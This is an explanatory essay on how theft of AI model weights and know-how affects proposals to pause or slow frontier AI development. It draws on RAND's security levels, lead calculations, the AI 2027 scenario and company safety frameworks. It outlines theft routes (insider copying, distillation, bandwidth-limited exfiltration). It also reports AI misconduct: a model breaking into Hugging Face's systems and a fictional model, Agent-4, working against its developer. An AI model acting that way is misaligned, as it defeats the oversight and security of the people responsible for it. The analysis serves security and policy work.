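# Security against model theft as a condition for pausing or slowing AI development

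## Pauses, leads and what can be stolen

Security against model theft means keeping rivals, criminals and foreign governments from copying a trained AI model or learning how its developer built it. It is mainly a computer security subject, but it also bears on proposals to pause or slow advanced AI development, because a developer that slows down relies on its rivals staying behind.

Suppose a developer's best model is nine months ahead of anything its nearest rival can build, and the developer stops training new models for six months so that its researchers can work on safety. If the rival continues at its old pace, the developer will still be three months ahead when it resumes training. But if the rival steals a copy of the model in the second week of the pause, both will have the same model. If the rival also has the chips and staff to build on it, it can spend about five and a half months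 doing so before the developer resumes.

### Leads and how developers spend them

A *lead* is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. The *usable lead* is the part of that time the leader can spend on delay or safety work without a rival overtaking it. The usable lead is normally shorter, because no developer knows exactly how far its rivals have come and a prudent one keeps some time in reserve.

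There are several ways to use a lead. A *pause* is a complete stop to training or research that raises the capability of frontier models, the most capable models of their day. A *slowdown* is any deliberate reduction in the speed of frontier development, and a pause is its extreme case. *Pacing*, a term in use since July 2026, means limiting the rate of frontier progress without stopping it.

If rivals keep a steady pace, a leader that works at a fraction *s* of its normal speed for *T* months gives up (1 − *s*) × *T* months of its lead. Six months at half speed loses three months of lead, and a full stop loses six. This formula doesn't cover theft, which can cut the lead to almost nothing in a day, however little the leader had slowed. The leader's speed still affects how far behind it ends up after a theft. If the developer in the example had been working at half speed, it would have ended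 the six months a little under three months behind the thief instead of five and a half.

A nine-month lead is realistic. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. That estimate compares released models on public benchmarks, and a developer and its rivals may each have better models they haven't released.

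Pausing first became a public issue in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for a verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. No leading developer stopped. In 2026 developers began discussing the idea themselves, and limited slowing got its present name from the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautioned against letting AI systems improve themselves without adequate human supervision. If every developer had stopped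 at once, as the letter proposed, their ranking would in principle have stayed the same. If a developer slows down alone, or with a few others, its lead limits how long it can do so before rivals overtake it.

### What the weights contain

The *weights* of a model are the numbers it learned in training. Training runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve its outputs. When training ends, the numbers stay fixed in a file. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

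The file of model weights contains almost everything the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND (2024), cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and noted that the weights also embody the data and methods used in training. A rival needs all of those inputs to reproduce the weights without stealing them. Someone who steals the weights still needs chips to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs a description of the model's architecture (how its calculations are arranged), but may be able to infer it from the weights.

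Theft of this kind copies the model, so the developer still has it and may not notice the theft. The thief can remove the safeguards the developer trained into it and, as Bengio and colleagues note, does not face the legal and commercial pressures that push a known company towards deploying it safely. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage and make races between developers worse. "Years" looks high given a measured lead of less than one year, but losing even that lead would be enough to spoil a developer's plan to pause.

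The size of the file helps the defender somewhat. RAND put frontier models in the terabytes. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. If the developer limits the machines that store the weights to one megabit per second, the same copy takes about six months, as long as the pause in the example. RAND proposes building such limits into the hardware as one of the measures against state attackers. Some of the experts it consulted thought the limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and bound to damage legitimate use of the model.

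### How know-how differs

*Know-how* covers the methods, code, research results and practical skill that go into building a model. RAND returned to the subject in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which examined one part of know-how, techniques and design knowledge. A developer cannot confine techniques to a few guarded servers, as it can its weights, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of researchers who need them every day. Some techniques are hard to steal because they are long and intricate, such as a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code. Others are very short. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on the highest level of AI security, described "algorithmic secrets" of only a couple of lines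 of code. An employee can give away a secret that short in conversation without meaning to.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a technique is and how easy it is to guard. Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The mechanism is simple enough that someone could have leaked it in a phone call.

Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately. A stolen technique helps only when the thief trains new models, but it can improve all of them. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months as techniques improved. A rival that stole eight months' worth of this progress could get the same result with roughly half the chips. It would still need those chips, along with data and engineers able to apply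 the techniques, so the same secret may be very useful to one thief and almost useless to another. An expert who studies stolen weights may also be able to work out how the developer improved the model.

A developer that wants to pause can protect its current model by guarding the weights, and its ability to build the next one by guarding the know-how, but it may succeed at only one of these.

In *distillation*, a rival sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This copies some of the original's ability without taking the file or the recipe. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A developer that pauses training but keeps selling access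 to its model leaves this route open, even if its servers are perfectly secure.

### RAND's five security levels

How secure a developer is depends on the attacker, since a defence that stops a criminal gang may not delay an intelligence agency for long. RAND's 2024 report therefore sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation, and matched each class to a security level, from SL1 to SL5.

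| Level | Attacker the level should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more skilled hackers who attack targets at random | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but starts with access |
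| SL4 | State-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources behind them |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | A thousand specialists with methods years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

An *insider* is anyone with legitimate access who steals or leaks a model, or helps an outsider do so. SL3 covers both insiders and the crime syndicates because stopping either takes a comparable investment, although some of the measures differ. An employee planted or bribed by a foreign state is harder to stop, because that employee has the state's resources as well as legitimate access.

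Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL2 the developer keeps its weights on servers and off laptops. At SL3 staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and fewer people have access. At SL4 the critical protections must be in hardware, because RAND assumes that a state can defeat software. At SL5 the developer keeps the weights, except those in production use, on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND also asks for independent layers of defence (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5), so that one failure does not expose the weights. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a developer with excellent network security can still lose its weights if it leaves a second copy unguarded.

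RAND's definitions of SL4 and SL5 do not guarantee protection against states. A system at SL4 can "likely" stop "most" standard operations by states, and RAND says only that one could plausibly claim SL5 stops most of their top-priority operations. These judgements come from a literature review and interviews with 32 experts, and nobody has measured success rates. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed widely about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

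Repeated attempts also matter, because the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred standard operations a year. If a defence had, for illustration, a 90 per cent chance of stopping any single operation, it would have only about a 35 per cent chance of stopping ten independent attempts in a row. The developer has to stop every attempt during a pause, because one success is enough to steal the model.

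A state might start trying to steal a model before a pause is announced. An SL4-class operation takes about a year and a top-priority one takes several, so if a model were copied in the second week of a pause, the operation would probably have started long before the pause did. Defences that a developer starts building on the day it pauses development may come too late to prevent the theft.

A developer's security level usually refers to how well it protects its model weights. Faisal reports that reviews that came to light in December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on this measure, a description Anthropic disputes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a parallel five-level scale for protecting techniques, based on the same five classes of attacker. A developer may be at different levels on the two scales.

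### The record of thefts so far

According to Bengio and colleagues, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have become public between then and early December 2026.

RAND knew of one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked beyond recall. A Meta model leaked in March 2023, and one from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. In both cases the weights got out through people who had legitimate access, not through a break-in. Meta had been sharing its weights with approved researchers, and Mistral had supplied its model to early customers.

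Intruders and insiders have also gained access to more than weights. Bengio and colleagues mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. In September 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI as part of a security test and reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). A hostile intruder with the same access could have taken valuable know-how.

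The lack of a confirmed weight theft is reassuring only to the extent that a theft would have been discovered. Criminals who stole a model might well sell it or post it online, so the lack of a confirmed theft is fair evidence that no criminals have taken a leading one. It is much weaker evidence that no state has. RAND wrote that most long-running state intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A government could copy a frontier model and run it in secret, and the developer might go through an entire pause believing that it still had its lead.

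## The case for securing models before slowing down

Some people who want more time for AI safety think a leading developer should secure its models before it slows down. Their argument has four steps:

1. Making a very capable AI system safe takes time, and researchers can do much of that work only on models that are already close to being dangerous.
2. A leading developer gets this time from its lead. Without a lead, any delay lets a rival reach dangerous capability first.
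3. A rival that steals the leader's model wipes out the lead, or much of it.
4. The leader should therefore protect its models first and slow down afterwards.

Step 3 depends on three assumptions that supporters don't always state. The rival must use the stolen model to speed up its own work. It must have enough compute (chips and data centres) to run the model and build on it. And it must be unwilling to slow down too, because a rival that also paused would not overtake anyone. Step 4 also assumes that the leader would use a protected lead to work on safety, when it could just as well use it to get further ahead.

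### Working out the usable lead

Suppose the leader needs *L* months at full speed to reach some dangerous level of capability, and the rival needs *R* months. If the leader wants a margin of *m* months in case its estimates are wrong, its usable lead is *R* − *L* − *m*.

Suppose a leader is ten months from the dangerous level and a rival that works at the same pace is nine months behind, so the rival will arrive in 19 months. If the leader wants to keep a margin of three months, its usable lead is six months (19 − 10 − 3), and it can spend 16 months on work that it could have finished in ten. If the rival steals the leader's current model today, the rival also needs only ten months. The usable lead falls to minus three months, so the leader has no time to slow down and would miss its three-month margin even at full speed.

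The result changes if the rival has less compute. Suppose it has half as much as the leader and works half as fast, but would still need nine months to catch up with the leader's current model. It would reach the dangerous level in 29 months without a theft and in 20 months with one. The leader's usable lead would be 16 months without the theft and seven with it. In both examples, the theft shortens the leader's usable lead by nine months, which is the time the rival would otherwise have spent catching up. The leader keeps whatever time it gains from working faster, unless the rival also steals techniques that let it do more with its chips.

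### An example with two companies

In practice neither side knows these numbers exactly. An example from an online discussion among AI safety researchers shows how much this uncertainty matters. Company X has a model that can automate 90 per cent of AI research. At full speed, X needs four months to train a better model and four more to train a superintelligent one, far more capable than any human. Company Y has a fifth of X's compute and works a fifth as fast, so each step would take it 20 months. Without X's weights, Y would first need about 18 months to build a comparable model.

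On these central estimates X has little to fear, because Y needs 40 months even with stolen weights and X needs eight. But the estimates could be wrong, so X plans with ranges that it thinks have an 80 per cent chance of containing the true figure. X's range for each of its own steps is two to eight months. It knows less about Y, so it allows for a step that would take one to 16 months with X's compute, or 5 to 80 months with Y's. Its range for the time Y would need to build a comparable model without stealing is 12 to 24 months.

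A cautious X plans for the low end of each range for Y. If X's weights are safe, it can count on 17 months (12 + 5) before Y reaches superintelligence, but only five if Y has stolen them.

| Months | Weights safe | Weights stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Y gets a model as good as X's, at the earliest | 12 | 0 |
| Y goes on from there to superintelligence, at the earliest | 5 | 5 |
| Time X can count on | 17 | 5 |
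| Time X needs at full speed | 8 | 8 |
| Usable lead, before any margin | 9 | −3 |

If X had 17 months to do eight months' work, it could put slightly more than half its compute into safety and still finish in time. It could also use that time to negotiate with Y and develop ways for each side to check the other's promises. If X had only five months, it might lose even if it did no extra safety work.

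Y's uncertainty adds to the pressure. Y thinks each of its own steps would take 10 to 40 months, and that each of X's could take anything from one to 16. If X runs into trouble while Y's work goes well, Y could win, so it has a reason to keep going. In the example, the decision-makers on each side think the other's victory would be better than extinction, but perhaps not by much. X hurries because Y might be fast, and Y hurries because X might be slow. Neither can verify a promise by the other to spend half its compute on safety. (Some people argue that rivals would race less if each had access to the other's models.)

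The example is too pessimistic in assuming five months for Y, because that is the low end for a single step and Y needs two. With ten months instead, X could count on 22 months if its weights are safe and ten if they are stolen, which leaves two months of usable lead after a theft. The low ends also tend to go together, because if the steps turn out to be easy for Y, they will probably be easy for X too, and X won't need eight months. X's chance of losing after a theft is therefore smaller than it appears in the table. But with either figure, the theft shortens the time X can count on by 12 months.

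### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument early and forcefully in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that AI as capable as human experts might be three or four years away and that American laboratories were guarding their work no better than ordinary start-ups. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, just as AI progress was about to become extremely fast. He argued that China could use such a model to speed up its own progress in the same way, even if it had been far behind. The United States would then have to race and would lose any margin for making the systems safe.

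Aschenbrenner thought a narrow win would still be dangerous because a lead of one to two months would leave no margin for safety. He thought a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin and could allow, for example, an extra six months of alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) during the period of fastest progress.

Aschenbrenner also warned that protecting weights against states takes years of preparation, because it needs new hardware and differently designed data centres. A country that reached the threshold unprepared would have to either press ahead and in effect hand the model to China, or wait for a crash security programme and risk losing its lead. He thought protecting know-how was even more urgent, because developers were already working out the techniques that later models would need, and a rival that stole them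 in 2024 could still use them years later. He valued such secrets at ten times the rival's compute, or more.

A common objection is that strict security slows research. Aschenbrenner replied that the United States would do better to keep 90 per cent of its speed than to lose its whole advantage. As a rough check, a 10 per cent loss of speed in the two-company example would turn X's eight months into about nine, while keeping the weights safe is worth 12 months. On average, X gains more time than it loses if the security measures cut the chance of theft by more than about seven percentage points.

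A single company with several domestic competitors has less reason than the country as a whole to trade speed for security, because the company bears the entire loss of speed while the whole country benefits from keeping the model out of foreign hands. Aschenbrenner called this a tragedy of the commons. He also thought that companies could not secure their models without the government. A security expert had told him that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority.

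Aschenbrenner predicted that key techniques would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. Successful spying of this kind rarely becomes public, so it is hard to say whether he was right.

Current leads are shorter than the one to two years Aschenbrenner hoped for. The Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act against Chinese evasion of chip export controls and against distillation. Anthropic would gain commercially from both measures, so its estimate calls for some caution. Smuggled chips and distillation could prevent a developer from holding the lead Aschenbrenner wanted even if its weights were perfectly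 safe.

### A stolen model in the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In early 2026 OpenBrain's security is at SL2, enough to stop a professional hacker making a moderate effort. By mid-year it reaches SL3. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's intelligence agencies believe they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, so they must choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one.

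In the fictional scenario AI 2027, Chinese spies wait until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. They use an insider's credentials to copy the model's file in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. With an upload limit of one megabit per second, copying the three-terabyte file would have taken about nine months.

The US government then helps OpenBrain secure its weights, but one spy keeps passing techniques to China until August. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, explains why know-how would continue to leak. Dean expected about 2,000 employees to have access to OpenBrain's most important recent techniques in 2026. Even if the company cut that number to 200 and watched them closely, he thought it likely that at least one would be a spy or acting under pressure from a foreign state.

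Even with the stolen model, DeepCent has much less compute than OpenBrain and works at about half its pace. But DeepCent is only two months behind in September 2027, when OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. The team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to an older model while it investigates. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a pause could give China the lead. The six-month lead OpenBrain had before the theft would have given it some room to investigate, but a two-month lead leaves almost none.

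*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which OpenBrain keeps racing and one in which it slows down. In the second, a committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain eventually shuts down Agent-4 and trains a weaker model whose reasoning humans can follow. The new model speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. By December 2027 the delay has cost OpenBrain its lead, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has a model of similar capability.

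OpenBrain recovers for two reasons. The US government makes the five trailing American developers sell OpenBrain most of their compute, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's. OpenBrain's security has reached SL4 to SL5 and DeepCent has locked down its own site, so neither can do the other much damage by hacking. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with a model that speeds up research 200 times, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's.

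In terms of the formula, OpenBrain gives up its entire head start and wins it back through speed alone. That works only if its models stay secure, because OpenBrain's extra compute would gain it very little if DeepCent could copy each new model as it appeared. The ending therefore supports securing models early, but it offers little reassurance to a company acting alone, which cannot take over its competitors' compute. OpenBrain also has to improve its security very quickly. Dean thought that going from level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months even if the government made it a top priority, and in the slowdown ending OpenBrain gets most or all of the way there in the ten months after the theft.

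*AI 2027* is a story, so it can show how a theft might matter but not how likely one is. The authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They chose 2027 because it seemed to them the single most likely year for such events, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They wrote that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. The team thought China was about as likely as not to steal later models as well. In the story, if DeepCent had also stolen Agent-4, OpenBrain would have had no lead left when the committee voted.

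The same group, a non-profit called the AI Futures Project, later described a closer race in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where OpenBrain has two American competitors that are each only one month behind. They got that close without stealing anything, so even if OpenBrain stopped every foreign spy, it would have at most a month to spend on safety. In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, force developers to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. Such a plan relies far less on one well-protected leader.

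### Greenblatt's plans for different leads

How much time security can protect depends on who is willing to act. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, sorted the possibilities by the level of political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

In Plan A, a strong international agreement removes most of the pressure to race, and the world can spread the transition to very powerful AI over roughly ten years. In Plan B, the US government makes extending American developers' lead a top security priority, which gives them one to three years for safety work. In Plan C, the government mostly stays out, but the leading developer is two to nine months ahead and is willing to use much of that time for safety work. In Plan D, the leading developer is unwilling to do so, and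 safety work falls to perhaps 10 to 30 concerned employees with a small share of the company's compute.

Theft does the most direct damage in Plans B and C, where developers rely on their lead over competitors for time to work on safety. Under Plan B, developers may have to keep their models from the most capable states for up to three years, long enough for those states to mount the large operations that SL5 is meant to stop, though the government would help protect the models. A Plan C developer has a lead of only months to protect, but must protect it largely by itself, and Aschenbrenner's expert doubted that a private company could hold out against a determined China. Under Plan A, the agreement provides the time, but a stolen model would still give a head start to any country that wanted to break the agreement. Security does much less for safety in Plan D, because the developer would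 not use most of its lead for safety work.

A long lead also lets a developer stop at a safer point. According to the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the leading project under Plan C should usually continue until its models are capable enough for it to prepare to hand work over to them, even though continuing carries some risk of losing control. A project with a large lead could pause earlier and still have time to prepare the handover, but such a lead is unlikely under Plan C.

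### The standard for models that speed up research tenfold

Greenblatt has also proposed a security standard for models that make AI research ten times as fast. He wants the weights of such a model protected to SL5. He defines this as an 80 to 90 per cent chance that an attempt to steal the weights would fail over two years, even if it were among China's three highest-priority cyber operations of the year. He wants the same level of protection to follow soon afterwards for know-how and against unauthorised use inside the company. An intruder who cannot copy a model might still run it secretly on the developer's chips, for instance to design weapons.

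Greenblatt's standard is stricter than the levels in Dean's forecast. A developer reaches one of Dean's levels if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its weights within two months. If the attacker made a fresh, independent attempt every two months, that developer would have about an 86 per cent chance of keeping its weights through a six-month pause, but only about 54 per cent over two years. To meet Greenblatt's standard, it would need a 98 to 99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt.

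"Ten times as fast" can mean that AI progress runs at ten times its old speed, or that AI does ten times as much research labour while a shortage of chips limits overall progress to a smaller speedup. In the second case, Greenblatt thinks complete protection against states may not be the most important thing, but he would still want SL5.

He did not think developers were on course to meet the standard and expected a last-minute scramble to reach it. Securing models late could lose much of the benefit. Suppose a developer with weak security builds a model that speeds up research tenfold, and China steals it at once. The US government then secures the developer, and every later model is safe. But China's research is now much faster too, so the United States has to race to stay ahead. If the same defences had been ready before the theft, the United States would have had a longer lead and a stronger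 position in negotiations.

A developer that prepares late may also have to stop work while it installs its defences. That pause would probably come too early, before the developer had the highly capable models that safety researchers would most want to study and use.

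## The case for halting until models are secure

Some critics of the AI race would accept an early pause. They argue that weak security is itself a reason to stop, because a developer that cannot protect a model is also building it for its rivals. The blogger Harjas (2026) makes this argument in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*.

Harjas argues that the United States should not let its AI developers push the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states. American developers often justify pushing ahead by saying that the United States must stay ahead of China. That reason holds only if they can keep what they build, and Harjas thinks they can't. Cybersecurity start-ups have broken into AI developers within hours, and Harjas's example is Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI, which the essay dates to July 2026. A state's hackers would easily do the same. The worst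 loss would be a superhuman automated researcher, an AI system better than people at AI research. A rival that stole one would erase the American lead just when developers needed that time for safety work.

Aschenbrenner argued from much the same premises that developers should secure their work and keep building. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, took a position closer to Harjas's in *The Leopold Model* (2024), his review of Aschenbrenner's essays. He thought advancing frontier models faster was a mistake, and better security was one of the things he would need to see before changing his mind.

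Harjas's argument is weakest in going from a break-in to a stolen model. Hacktron's break-in suggests that a state could steal know-how, but it is weaker evidence that a state could copy terabytes of weights.

The US government has already asked for one narrow halt, partly out of fear of theft. According to an Axios report from 6 December, reposted by the forum user interstice (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the National Security Agency that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether every company complied. A developer loses little of its lead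 in a halt this narrow, because the rest of its research continues.

### The rule in company safety frameworks

Many developers have published safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the protection each one requires. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared 12 of these frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They think a framework should set a required level of protection, including security against theft, for each danger threshold, and that a developer should commit to pausing development or deployment if it cannot provide that protection, until it can. Harjas's rule is stricter because it requires security against state attackers and binds every American developer.

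Most of the frameworks used loose phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing, and it was not clear who had the final say. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do.

### Anthropic's revisions

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the measures each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before its models reached the next level. Those measures included security, so failing to protect the weights in time would have meant a pause.

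Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment. An executive told TIME that such promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The July 2026 version of the policy explains the reasoning more fully as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

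The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Three of its four capability thresholds involve the theft of weights:

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommended for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help in making known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its existing protections, which include security controls | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
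| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up research in key fields, including AI | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical development work, which AI checks for threats | Security roughly at SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

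Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It has made some further commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations too.

The difference is largest at the research threshold, which a model can meet by doubling the pace of AI progress. If SL4 were a condition for continuing, and the disputed reviews that put Anthropic no higher than SL3 were right, the company would have to stop when a model reached this threshold. Under the current policy, it can continue while it works on its defences.

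Anthropic's reason for the change is stronger for some safety measures than for security. A developer that skips a lengthy safety test may stay ahead of a less careful rival. But if it skips security and that rival steals the model, it loses the lead that was its reason for not pausing. The argument applies better to competitors that do not steal models, such as other American companies, which could overtake Anthropic during a pause.

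Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic delayed a model partly for security. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, back by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also proposed blocking the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. If this became law, it would restore much of the original rule and also bind Anthropic's American competitors.

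### OpenAI's wording

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, OpenAI graded models by risk and committed to stop developing any model still graded "critical" after safeguards. It also promised appropriate security against theft for any model graded "high" or "critical" before safeguards. But the halt depended only on the risk grade, so a developer could in principle fall short on security without having to stop.

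The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during development too, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. This implies that OpenAI would have to stop development if it lacked those safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what counts as sufficient, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

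This rule was nearly tested in August 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that another OpenAI model, Astra, might have Critical capability in hacking. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and many other jobs involving Astra stayed paused until they met new security requirements. It planned to move safety and alignment work to the new systems first. OpenAI wrote that the changes had been very costly and had delayed its research.

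OpenAI was in effect halting until secure, one job at a time, but its aim was to contain its models, whereas Harjas wants developers to prevent theft. Some of OpenAI's measures, such as isolated networks and fewer standing access rights, would also hinder a thief, but an employee with legitimate access to the weights might still be able to copy them. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

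### The security duty in EU law

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to provide adequate cybersecurity protection for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act's preamble lists model theft among the threats.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes its cybersecurity requirements as extensive. Developers that sign the Code must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. Whether they include foreign intelligence agencies depends on which other attackers the developer expects.

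Signatories also agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Poor security could therefore stop development under the Code, but the developer makes that judgement itself. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act, demand changes, and restrict or withdraw its model from the EU market. It has much less power over training, because the Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. A company that kept an insecure model for its own use outside Europe could probably continue training it.

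Under California law, developers can face fines of up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law could make a promise to pause more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

### What a halt protects

A halt stops the developer from adding to what a thief can take, but it doesn't protect the weights that already exist, and rivals keep working in the meantime. The earlier example of a leader ten months from a dangerous level of capability, with an equally fast rival nine months behind it, shows how these effects combine. Suppose the leader needs six months to secure its models and can either keep training during that time or halt.

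| What the rival does | If the leader keeps training | If the leader halts for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Steals nothing | Leader arrives in month 10, rival in month 19 | Leader in month 16, rival in month 19 |
| Steals the newest model just before the defences are ready | Both in month 10 | Both in month 16 |
| Steals the current model today | Both in month 10 | Leader in month 16, rival in month 10 |

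Halting does not leave the leader further ahead in any of these cases. If there is no theft, the leader loses six months of its lead, and if the theft happens today, the rival reaches the dangerous level six months before the leader. Halting helps when the theft happens late, because the thief gets a model six months less advanced and both sides reach the dangerous level six months later than they otherwise would.

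Halting is therefore easier to defend as a way to delay dangerous AI than as a way to preserve a lead. The case for it is stronger if halting also speeds up security work. The developer could move engineers to security, and could store its newest weights offline if nobody needed to run the model. If the defences were ready in three months instead of six, the developer would lose half as much of its lead and thieves would have half as long to break in.

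A developer that halts alone also removes only one target. If three American companies have comparable models and equally weak security, and one of them halts, a foreign state can still steal from the other two. Harjas avoids this problem by asking the country to restrain all its developers, which would address Anthropic's worry about domestic competitors. Even then, China's own developers would still catch up at their normal pace.

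### When the two rules agree

"Halt until secure" and "secure before halting" lead to the same action when the developer can finish its defences well within its usable lead. The leader in the example has a usable lead of six months, so a six-week delay to strengthen security would leave it about four and a half months. Someone who wants to protect the lead and someone who objects to building insecure models could both support that delay.

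The two positions conflict when the defences would take longer to build than the lead lasts. If the leader stopped for the 12 months that Dean allowed for getting from security level 3 to level 5, it would lose its nine-month lead and fall three months behind, even without any theft. Those who want to secure first would keep training while they build the defences, accepting that a thief might get a better model. Harjas would stop, because continuing could give China a superhuman automated researcher.

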